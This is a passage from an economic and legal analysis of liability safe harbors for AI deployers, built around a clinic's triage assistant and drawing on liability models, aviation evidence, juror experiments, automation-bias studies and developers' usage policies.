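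Hidden safety also undermines Hay and Spier's reason for putting the buyer first in line to pay. They explain that buyers in their model can observe the product, whereas manufacturers can't observe or control how buyers use it. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the opposite may be closer to the truth. The clinic knows little about the model, and the developer may be able to see how the clinic uses it, if privacy rules and the contract allow. The argument for making buyers primarily liable is weaker in that case. (It is stronger for an open-weight model, which a clinic can download and run out of the developer's sight.)

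Buyers also need a roughly correct view of the danger. If clinics believe that the yearly risk is 1 percent and that the fix would halve it, each clinic will value the fix at $5,000, for a total of $500,000. The developer would have to earn that full amount from the fix to break even.

Limited resources have the same effect. Suppose a clinic has only $250,000 in assets and insurance, so it can pay no more than that for a $1 million harm. Cutting the risk of that harm by 2 percentage points saves the clinic $5,000, instead of the $20,000 it would save if it could pay in full. When buyers can't pay in full, Hay and Spier recommend keeping them liable up to the limit of their assets and making the manufacturer cover the shortfall. The AI LEAD Act reverses this order, making the developer liable first and the clinic the backup.

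Moving liability does not help if injured patients rarely recover damages. If only one in five does, the fix saves the liable party $400,000, which is less than it costs, so a selfish developer would skip it under either rule. In this case, raising the number of successful claims would do more for safety than choosing the right defendant.

Clinics also differ in risk, so a single fee that covers the developer's liability makes low-risk clinics pay for accidents at high-risk ones. Hay and Spier illustrate this problem with a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of its buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99, while 1 percent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer is liable, the average harm of $3 raises the price to $13, the harmless buyers stop buying, and the price rises to $310 for the remaining 1 percent. A developer could avoid much of this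 by charging more for riskier uses, but it would need to know what each customer does with the model.

### A developer that bargains with many customers

Few companies can build the most capable foundation models, so a perfectly competitive market describes the industry poorly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, a mistake much like the one in *Moffatt*. In the main version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents, so the developer is in the same position as one that is immune from liability.

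The game has four steps. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the developer over its access fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety to add through their own training, and finally they compete for customers. Each party looks ahead and maximizes its profit.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n measures the developer's safety investment and k the firm's own, both in examples of training data. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how expensive imperfect training is. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the developer's general data carries over to the firm's particular task. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own. If β is also one half,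 the firm has to quadruple the total in the brackets to halve the cost of accidents.

In equilibrium, each firm has a target for the total and adds whatever the developer's contribution leaves missing. If the target is 100 and the developer provides 2,500 examples, worth 50, the firm adds 50. If the developer provides 6,400 examples, worth 80, the firm adds only 20. The product is equally safe in both cases. The developer's extra work saves the firms money, and it improves safety only once the developer has passed the firms' target by itself. This pessimistic result depends on treating the two investments as substitutes. In the clinic example, the nurses catch mistakes that the fix would miss, so a better model would still improve safety if the nurses stayed in place.

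Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little because it pays for safety before it negotiates the fees, and the firms then have no reason to pay it the full value of the improvement. If the developer's bargaining power is one half and it charges a flat subscription, it bears the full cost of its investment but receives half of the firms' gain. In that case, if ρ is one half and the firms still add training of their own, the developer invests a quarter of the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit.

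The firms would be better off if they could jointly pay the developer to do more safety work. But each one negotiates alone, and no single clinic would spend $500,000 on a fix that saves it $20,000. At least 25 clinics would have to agree to contribute the full $20,000 each. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidize the developer's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

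How the developer charges also affects how much it can collect. A fee for each token (a small piece of text that the model processes) raises the firm's cost of serving each customer, so the firm serves fewer of them and rivals expand. Each dollar the developer collects then costs the firm more than a dollar, which limits how much the developer can charge. Suppose that 100 clinics compete, that patients see their services as moderate substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and that the developer's bargaining power is 0.3. By Tsoy's formulas, a subscription captures 30 percent of the value of the fix, or $600,000, which is enough for the developer to make it. Token fees capture about 23 percent, or roughly $450,000, which is not enough. Clinics don't compete quite as the model assumes, so the exact figures mean little, but the example suggests that how a developer charges could decide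 whether a safe harbor matters.

Tsoy concludes in an appendix that competition among developers lowers their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. A clinic that can switch to another model can bargain for a lower fee, but it can do so whether or not its current developer has made the fix, so the fix still raises the fee by the same amount. The conclusion assumes that switching is costly. Without switching costs, price competition drives developers' profits to zero and they leave the market.

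Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors that become rarer as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophic risks, for which nobody has a comparable curve relating risk to training data. Its main benchmarks also leave out harm to the public that firms do not pay for, so a developer whose investment meets them could still be investing too little from the patients' point of view.

### What changes when the developer shares the liability

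In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for some of the harm. If a regulator divides a fixed amount of liability between the developer and the firms, the fees rise, but the safety investments and everyone's profits stay the same.

In the clinic example, suppose the assistant is worth $100,000 a year to each clinic before accidents, running it costs the developer nothing, and the developer's bargaining power is 0.2. If the clinics are liable, each one gains $60,000 after expected damages without the fix and pays a fifth of that, $12,000, as its fee. With the fix, the gain is $80,000 and the fee is $16,000. The extra $4,000 per clinic adds up to $400,000, which is less than the fix costs.

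If the developer is instead liable for all damages, its fee without the fix must cover $40,000 of expected damages plus the developer's $12,000 share, for a total of $52,000. With the fix, the fee is $20,000 plus $16,000, or $36,000. The fix saves the developer $20,000 per clinic in damages but lowers its fee by $16,000, so the developer again gains only $4,000 per clinic and does not make the fix.

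So a safe harbor may fail to change the decision even when the developer captures less than a quarter of the value. It works only if the fee falls by less than the developer's expected liability. That might happen because the developer sells at a list price, or because the clinics don't know that the fix has reduced its expected damages and so don't ask for a discount. If the fee stayed at $52,000, the developer would keep the whole $20,000 per clinic and would make the fix. Clinics that can't see the fix also won't pay an immune developer more for making it, which gives the safe harbor more effect.

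Tsoy's neutrality result also depends on a strong assumption made in the appendix, that each firm and the developer bargain over the fee and the firm's safety investment together. They bargain over both because a liable developer wants its customers to take some care. In the main model, the firms choose their investment after agreeing on the fee. If they still did so when the developer bore all the liability, they would have no accident costs of their own and no reason to invest. For the clinics, the developer would have to require the nurse in the contract and check that she was there. A developer with thousands of small customers may find that impractical.

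The AI LEAD Act would also do more than divide existing liability, because most of the developer's liability under the bill would be new. Tsoy finds that new liability gives the developer more reason to prevent accidents, but also makes the whole business less profitable, so the companies serve fewer customers and have less reason to invest. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the harm, and the second is larger if most accidents would happen anyway. The sponsors' claim is therefore more plausible for fixable problems, such as an assistant that never asks a patient's age, than for unavoidable errors.

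### A safety standard that makes products less safe

Rules aimed at deployers can also affect developers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either of them. The two companies first agree on how to share the revenue, then the developer invests, followed by the specialist.

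In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer raises safety from zero, the specialist can then raise it further, and each pays the square of the increase it makes. They split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

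Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a safety level the final product already exceeds. The developer can then invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Safety falls to 0.49, and the developer keeps its half of the revenue, 0.245. The specialist spends about 0.240 and keeps only 0.005, but it still goes ahead because abandoning the product would earn it nothing.

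The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker floor can reduce safety more. With the same equal split, the developer prefers to invest nothing whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce final safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both sides something, some floor below the unregulated level of safety has this effect.

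The collapse in the developer's investment is a less general result, because it depends on the equal split staying in place after the regulator announces the floor. If the two companies renegotiate to maximize their combined profit, as they do in the paper's formal proof, the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and still invests 0.245. Final safety is 0.49, as before. The specialist loses the most, with its profit falling to zero.

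Floors on both companies work much better in this model. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company keeps 0.25, more than the 0.1875 it earned without regulation. The companies couldn't reach this outcome without the floors. If the developer invested 0.5, the specialist would do better by stopping at a final safety of 0.75, which would earn it 0.3125 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it invests less. Both companies might reasonably lobby for the floors because they assure each company that the other will do its part.

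Tsoy doesn't find that weak floors backfire, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and their less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The downstream company's response is especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated downstream specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer does. If the developer cuts its investment, final safety falls by the same amount and the developer loses revenue. The floor removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, firms fill the gap even without a floor because they pay for accidents, so a floor below their own target changes nothing.

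The timing of the bargaining matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it can't cut its safety work and keep the same fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer secures its share of the revenue before it invests. A standard fixed-price contract might be closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, at least until it comes up for renewal. In Tsoy's model, a floor above the firms' target never reduces the developer's investment and may increase it, but if the floor is too strict, the firms may stop using the model.

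Neither paper analyzes a deployer safe harbor. A rule that protects a clinic only if a nurse reviews messages looks a little like a floor on the specialist, but it would leave the developer liable for the harm that remains. Laufer and colleagues' model has no accident victims and no damages, so a developer that relies on the specialist loses nothing as long as the specialist meets the floor. A liable developer that relied on the nurses and skipped its own fix would be liable for every heart attack they missed. The backfiring result is therefore a better argument against laws that demand care from deployers and nothing from developers than against safe harbors of this kind.

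## What protected deployers do about safety

Only the business that uses a model can take certain precautions, and a safe harbor removes part of its reason for taking them. The developer of the triage assistant, for example, can improve it for all 100 clinics at once, but it cannot read a patient's message at two in the morning. How much less careful the business becomes depends on how much of its care came from fear of lawsuits.

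### Precautions that only the clinic can take

A clinic that deploys an AI assistant decides what to use it for. It could let the assistant rank requests for repeat prescriptions but send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse. It can also test the assistant on last year's messages, whose outcomes it knows, before using it on this year's. Testing on its own messages matters because an assistant that performs well nationally may do badly at a clinic where most patients are over 70 or write in a second language.

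Once the assistant is running, a nurse can check its rankings, and the clinic can teach its receptionist to spot wrong ones. The manager can collect reports of mistakes and switch the assistant off. The developer can make these tasks easier, for example by adding an alarm for unread messages, but can't do them for the clinic.

These precautions take staff time, which many clinics lack. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, medical assistants or care coordinators usually read patients' messages first, and practices that serve poorer patients are often short of them. AI triage appeals to such practices partly because it could find urgent messages without extra staff. A rule that a nurse must check every ranking therefore makes the clinic pay for staff time that it bought the assistant to save.

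### Why a protected clinic would drop the nurse

Suppose the developer in the previous section's example has already made the fix. At each clinic, a nurse who costs $10,000 a year then prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so a clinic that pays for all the harm will employ one.

If the clinics instead have full protection and the developer's usage terms don't mention review, each clinic saves $10,000 by dropping the nurse and loses nothing. Together the clinics save $1 million, but expected harm rises by $1.5 million, a net loss of $0.5 million a year. The developer pays for the extra harm, or the patients bear it if they can't recover damages.

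A liable developer would probably require nurse review in its terms. A clinic that skipped the review would lose its protection and face up to $20,000 a year in expected damages, twice the cost of the nurse. The requirement recovers the $0.5 million only if the nurse actually reads the messages.

| Review at the 100 clinics | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
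| None | $0.5m | $2.0m | $2.5m |
| As effective as assumed | $1.5m | $0.5m | $2.0m |
| Catches a third of the remaining harm | $1.5m | $1.3m | $2.8m |
| Paid for, catches nothing | $1.5m | $2.0m | $3.5m |

A nurse with 300 messages to clear might mark each one as reviewed after only a glance. The clinic's records would look perfect, but its patients would be no safer. Once the developer has made the fix, review is worthwhile only if the nurse prevents at least half of the remaining harm. The example assumes that she prevents three quarters. The developer might also write terms that no clinic could meet, in which case no clinic would be protected.

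### Checking as a share of the loss

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about a whole economy in which AI agents do much of the work and people can check only part of it. Each deployer in their model chooses an amount of checking, v, which costs it κ(v), and each extra unit costs more than the last. The deployer bears a share ϑ of the loss that unchecked mistakes cause to society. It stops checking where

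κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L · ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more checking, and the right side is what the deployer gains from it. L is the amount of work that AI does, and 1 − τ measures how far that work departs from what people want. The last term is the increase in s, the share of work that people can reliably verify, when V, the total checking by all deployers, goes up. It would be best for society if every deployer acted as if ϑ were 1. As ϑ falls towards zero, so does the right side, and deployers stop checking.

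In the model, one deployer's checking also helps the others. If one clinic finds and reports that the assistant misreads a common abbreviation, 99 others benefit, but the clinic isn't paid for that benefit. Clinics may therefore check too little even without a safe harbor.

The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part, leaving the full formal treatment for a later version. It seems right about the direction, but in practice the decline may come in steps, since a clinic either employs the night nurse or doesn't. Paying her $10,000 is worthwhile to a clinic only if it bears at least two thirds of the $15,000 of harm she prevents, so a rule that halved the clinic's share would lead it to stop employing her, just as full immunity would.

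The proposed remedies, which include strict liability, mandatory insurance and compulsory audit trails, all work by making deployers bear more of the loss. A conditional safe harbor could do the same when deployers skip particular precautions. A clinic that loses its protection if it skips review has a strong reason to review, but no legal reason to take precautions that the terms leave out.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

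Moving liability from a maker to a user normally changes what both do, which makes it hard to measure the user's response alone. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 came close to isolating that response. It ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that cutoff in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study the planes' owners and pilots. The manufacturers had designed those planes decades earlier and could do little to change them, so any sudden change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

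In their 2008 working paper of the same title, Helland and Tabarrok matched a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the US registry, covering 1982 to 2003, to accident records. They compared planes over 18 with younger ones, before and after the law, controlling for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and type of use. The yearly probability of an accident, which was about 0.74 percent, fell by about 11 percent for the planes that lost coverage. The fall was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after 1994. The effect vanished when they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, which suggests that nothing else about a plane turning 18 explains it. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15 percent, but it was not statistically significant.

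In a blog post on the published version, Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok put the reduction at 13.6 percent.

Much of the change came from flying less or at safer times. In the working paper, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying fell by about two thirds from a low starting point. Precautions were harder to measure because the records cover only planes that had accidents, which are not typical. So Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, reasoning that a sudden storm hits careful and careless pilots alike. In that group, planes that had lost coverage were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and to be wearing seat belts.

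The law protected the maker and left the loss with users, who became more careful. A deployer safe harbor would do the reverse, which suggests that users relieved of the loss would become less careful.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to clinics. Pilots risk their own lives, so they had a strong reason to be careful even when they could sue, yet the prospect of compensation still made a difference. A clinic manager mostly risks other people's lives, so liability is probably a larger part of the manager's reasons to be careful, and removing it could reduce safety more. But the effect could also be smaller, because a pilot can decide not to fly at night, whereas a clinic's care depends on employees who would not pay the damages under either rule. Helland and Tabarrok warn that users of other products might respond differently because aviation is heavily regulated and gives its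 customers a great deal of safety information.

The study also doesn't show how a safe harbor affects what developers build, because the aircraft makers could no longer change the planes. Evidence on how liability affected the makers is less encouraging for shifting liability to developers. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new small planes fell by 90 percent. Pilots kept flying old planes or built their own, and the aging of the fleet alone raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. Clinics could similarly turn to cheaper, less careful suppliers if liability raised the price of a good model. The effect would probably be smaller, though, because old software is much easier to replace than an old plane.

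### How jurors treat doctors who follow the AI

How much protection a safe harbor adds depends on how much deployers already have in court. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) tested how jurors might judge doctors who use AI advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who received standard advice reduced their risk of liability by accepting it. Rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk.

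Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants and a scenario in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. The 1,202 Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Doctors who accepted standard advice scored 5.45 on average, and those who rejected it scored 4.74. For nonstandard advice, the scores were close, at 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it. The pattern was broadly similar among 248 German physicians, whose opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

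So jurors already give some protection to people who follow conventional advice, and a statute would add less for them than it might seem. A gap of 0.7 points could sway a close case, but it wouldn't get a doctor out of the lawsuit early. The participants also rated a single decision on their own, without lawyers or other jurors.

The clinic's nurse also checks the AI's advice rather than simply following it, more like a radiologist who looks at a scan that an AI system has already read. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a case where a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three quarters when the AI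 had found it. When participants learned how often the AI's all-clear is wrong, the share siding with the patient when both had missed the bleeding fell from a half to a third.

This leniency arises in the cases that review is meant to prevent. A nurse who agrees with the assistant's mistakenly low ranking is in the same position as the radiologist who, like the AI, missed the bleeding. She would get even more sympathy if the developer had published the assistant's error rate, although a published error rate is a good reason to check more carefully.

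Jurors do seem to reward a better procedure. The same research group asked 282 people about a radiologist who overruled an AI system's correct warning. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, but only 52.9 percent did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Ordinary negligence law therefore gives a clinic some reason to have its nurse judge a message before she sees the ranking, and immunity would remove that reason. But the AI was right in both versions, and AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news site, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps the defendant when the AI misses the problem.

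### How much reviewers catch

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment closest to the clinic's problem. Twenty primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft failed to recognize signs of a possible blood clot. At least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four, but 90 percent said they trusted the AI.

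A nurse paid $10,000 at each clinic who catches a third of the remaining harm would prevent about $6,700 of it, so the required review would cost more than it saved. Without the developer's fix, the risk would be 4 percent instead of 2, and catching a third of the harm would prevent about $13,300, which is more than her pay. A better model thus makes an imperfect reviewer less valuable. It may also make her less attentive. The researchers who ran the message experiment suspect that people relax when most drafts are fine. Requiring her to read only the riskiest messages, such as those from older patients, could be better value than requiring her to read them all.

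Neither training nor experience reliably stops people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Researchers had planted errors in half of the suggestions available to one group, and that group's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The researchers chose the errors in both studies, so the results are better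 evidence of how people respond to a model's errors than of how often a good model makes them.

People who notice an AI system's mistake may still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and flagged 44 percent of the planted errors, but they often did not change their own ratings. A nurse could likewise doubt how an AI system ranked a message and still not move it up the queue.

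Human review reduces errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This is likely because a misheard drug name looks wrong on the page, whereas nothing on the page shows that a symptom is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. The clinic's nurse has the patient's own words in front of her, which should help, but they may leave out the patient's age or how long the pain has lasted.

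Careful review is also slow. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that Dartmouth researchers found doctors can take longer to edit AI drafts than to write replies from scratch. A protected clinic that counted on saving time would be tempted to keep the drafts and cut the editing.

A clinic could buy a second AI system to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may miss the same errors, so the checks look reassuring while errors get through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example from AI-written clinical notes. Its eight basic AI checker designs were good at spotting false or altered statements when they could compare a note with a correct copy, but did little better than chance at spotting missing facts. On single notes, as a clinic would use it,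 the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of notes without one. Two improved methods flagged 24.6 and 36.9 percent of notes with omissions, with few false alarms, which is roughly how well the doctors in the message experiment did.

A safe harbor that encouraged more clinics to adopt an AI assistant could still save lives even if each clinic checked it less than it should, because a poorly supervised assistant may do better than an overworked receptionist. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 doctors handled 260 difficult simulated consultations. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with AI help and 62.3 percent without it. Doctors also seemed more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when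 the AI suggested it, though that result was not statistically conclusive.

### Reasons for care that a safe harbor leaves in place

Deployers have reasons to be careful besides lawsuits. A protected clinic would still employ the nurse if each harm she prevented would otherwise cost it about $670,000, for example in lost patients or a regulator's penalty.

A clinic could suffer a loss of that size through damage to its reputation if a local newspaper reported that its software had ranked a heart attack as routine. Often, though, the patient will not know that software was involved. A national hospital chain has more to fear than a single clinic because it has more patients and more journalists watching it. It would also have more harms to learn from.

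Professional duties reach further, because doctors and nurses are responsible for their own work. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that a doctor who trusted a machine would still be at fault if it failed to prevent a suicide. The AI LEAD Act would probably leave state negligence claims in place, so that expectation would still be reasonable if the bill passed. Tacconelli and colleagues add that malpractice norms influence doctors indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' requirements. An insurer might require a nurse even if the developer's terms did not.

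However, a professional duty to check does not guarantee that people will. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial judge noticed, though both were obliged to check, and the judge relied on the nonexistent decisions in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Looking up a citation is much easier than judging whether a vague message describes a heart attack.

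Regulators can require review regardless of who pays for accidents. Catalini and colleagues predict from their model that deployers will hire expert checkers where liability is strong or the regulatory bar is high, such as in healthcare, financial services and defense. Their prediction doesn't account for how hard it is to inspect the quality of review. An inspector can easily confirm that a clinic employs a nurse, but not that she reads the messages properly.

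These pressures are much weaker outside the licensed professions. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice about cancellations has no licensing board, and its customers' losses are usually too small to attract a regulator or a reporter. A safe harbor with the same conditions for every deployer would probably reduce care most in businesses like this one.

Liability may also affect safety less than its defenders assume. If only one injured patient in five recovers damages, the nurse saves an unprotected clinic about $3,000 a year in expected payments, much less than the $10,000 she costs. A clinic that employs her anyway must have other reasons and would probably keep her after a safe harbor took effect.

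## How developers write the terms that decide who is liable

If a clinic loses its protection by breaking the developer's terms, the developer can influence how often that happens through the precautions it requires. It can choose precautions that every clinic can take or ones that most clinics will neglect. Each clinic that neglects them becomes liable for its patients' injuries, and the developer pays less.

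### What the policies contain

Developers put most of their rules in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept as part of the contract. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them and the Technology Innovation Institute's only six. All 30 banned illegal content, but only eight restricted medical advice. Klyman contrasts these policies with model cards, which describe a model's intended and out-of-scope uses but are not enforceable contracts. A safe harbor that depended on everything the developer had documented would give model cards legal force they now lack.

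The current policies of three large developers all affect a triage clinic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The policy lists triage among the high-risk uses. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before a patient receives it as advice or the clinic uses it to carry out a decision. The clinic must also tell patients that AI was involved.

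OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, but do not define how soon or how thorough the review must be. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions in healthcare that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision". A clinic might meet the supervision requirement by checking a sample of rankings each month.

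The careful clinic, where a nurse reads every low-ranked message within an hour, probably complies with OpenAI's and Google's rules. Whether it complies with Anthropic's rule is doubtful, because the ranking has already sent the message to the bottom of the queue by the time she reads it. The clinic's protection could therefore depend on which supplier it uses, even if its practice stays the same.

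Developers also change their terms. OpenAI lists 14 revisions since February 2021 and announced the latest 30 days before it took effect. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. A software company that sold triage rankings to clinics could perhaps have relied on the old exclusion, but it can't now. A statute would need to specify which version applies, presumably the one in force when the accident happened.

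If the clinic gets the model through a software company, it may have to follow terms it has never seen. Anthropic, for example, applies its policy to the end users of products that contain its models. A product built on several models comes with several policies, which may differ considerably. In 2024, Klyman found that Anthropic's policy agreed with those of the other developers on Amazon's cloud service in fewer than 60 percent of the 127 categories.

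### Why a developer might not enforce its terms

A developer that enforced its terms could warn a clinic before a patient was hurt. Klyman found little public information on whether developers enforced their terms. Of 14 developers that had released transparency reports, 10 gave some general details of enforcement and 8 disclosed whether customers could appeal. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its policy.

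Developers now describe more fully how they enforce their terms. Anthropic monitors use and may warn customers, slow their access or cut them off. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a support page, describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. But these methods mainly catch what passes through the developer's own servers, so a developer can't see, for example, a nurse reading messages at a clinic.

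A safe harbor would also give a developer less reason to check whether deployers follow its terms. Suppose a clinic has not been reviewing its rankings as the terms require. If the developer reminds the clinic and it starts to comply, the developer becomes liable for the next patient injured there. If the developer says nothing, the clinic remains liable. Lawmakers could bar developers from relying on breaches they knew about and tolerated, but developers could then try not to find out about them.

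### Narrow intended uses and broad prohibitions

A developer can advertise a use and still disclaim it. MedGemma is Google's collection of open models for medical text and images. Google DeepMind's product page says the models support "preclinical interviews, triaging, and clinical decisions", but a note lower on the page says Google doesn't intend the outputs to directly inform diagnosis, decisions about patients or any other clinical practice. In its developer guide, *MedGemma*, Google also names triaging as a possible use, but warns that the models are not yet clinical-grade and tells developers to validate whatever they build. The license does not permit direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*.

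This is a reasonable way to release a model that other companies will adapt and test. Under a safe harbor tied to intended use, however, the same wording could let the developer of a medical model avoid liability for almost everything people do with it. A software company might build a triage assistant on the model, test it properly and sell it to clinics, then learn only after an accident that the wording made every clinical use unintended.

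Broad prohibitions work similarly. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses that risk death or bodily harm, including operating "heavy machinery", which it did not define. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly have breached the policy by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. A general ban on illegal use is even broader. A clinic that kept patients' messages longer than state privacy law allows would be in breach, even though the violation has nothing to do with a missed heart attack.

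A developer has little to lose by adding a prohibition it never enforces. Klyman suggests this as one reason developers that release their models for download, and so can't easily monitor them, listed more prohibitions on average (24.5) than those that don't (20). Another is that many of these developers reuse standard licenses.

OpenAI has already relied on its rules in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reported that the company's response blamed his "misuse" of the system. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes a longer list from the filing, including unauthorized, unintended and unforeseeable use. Raine was a consumer, but a developer could make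 the same argument against a deployer such as a clinic. Klyman had written the year before that users are often the wrong people to hold responsible for breaking such rules. It may be fair to blame someone who maliciously spreads material about self-harm, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

### Warnings in place of fixes

Suppose the developer's tests show that the triage assistant ranks short messages too low when they leave out the patient's age. The developer can make the fix from the earlier example or add a sentence to the documentation telling clinics to have a nurse check low-ranked messages. Even if every clinic follows this instruction, the nurses' checks cost twice as much as the fix and prevent less harm, but the developer pays nothing for them.

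Even so, a developer that is liable for harm at compliant clinics would not normally rely on the warning alone. If every clinic obeyed it, the developer would still owe $2.5 million a year for mistakes the nurses missed, and the fix would remove $2 million of that. The developer would be tempted to issue the warning instead of making the fix only if many clinics ignored the warning and lost their protection.

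### Duties too costly to keep

Let b be the share of clinics that breach the review requirement and so become liable for their own patients' injuries. The fix still cuts the risk at every clinic, but it saves the developer damages only at clinics that comply. The developer's gain from the fix is therefore

$2m × (1 − b)

The fix costs $0.5 million, so the developer stops paying for it once more than 75 percent of the clinics are in breach. In the table, the clinics in breach have no review, and the developer's cost is the fix plus the damages it owes. Its fees stay the same throughout.

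| Clinics in breach | Developer's gain from the fix | Does it make the fix? | Developer's yearly cost | Expected harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0m | Yes | $1.0m | $0.5m |
| 50% | $1.0m | Yes | $0.75m | $1.25m |
| 70% | $0.6m | Yes | $0.65m | $1.55m |
| 80% | $0.4m | No | $0.5m | $3.7m |

As more clinics breach, the developer's cost falls and the harm to patients grows. When 80 percent of clinics breach, dropping the fix saves the developer $100,000 and adds $2 million of expected harm. The developer is better off than if every clinic complied, so it has a financial reason to write a duty that clinics will not keep.

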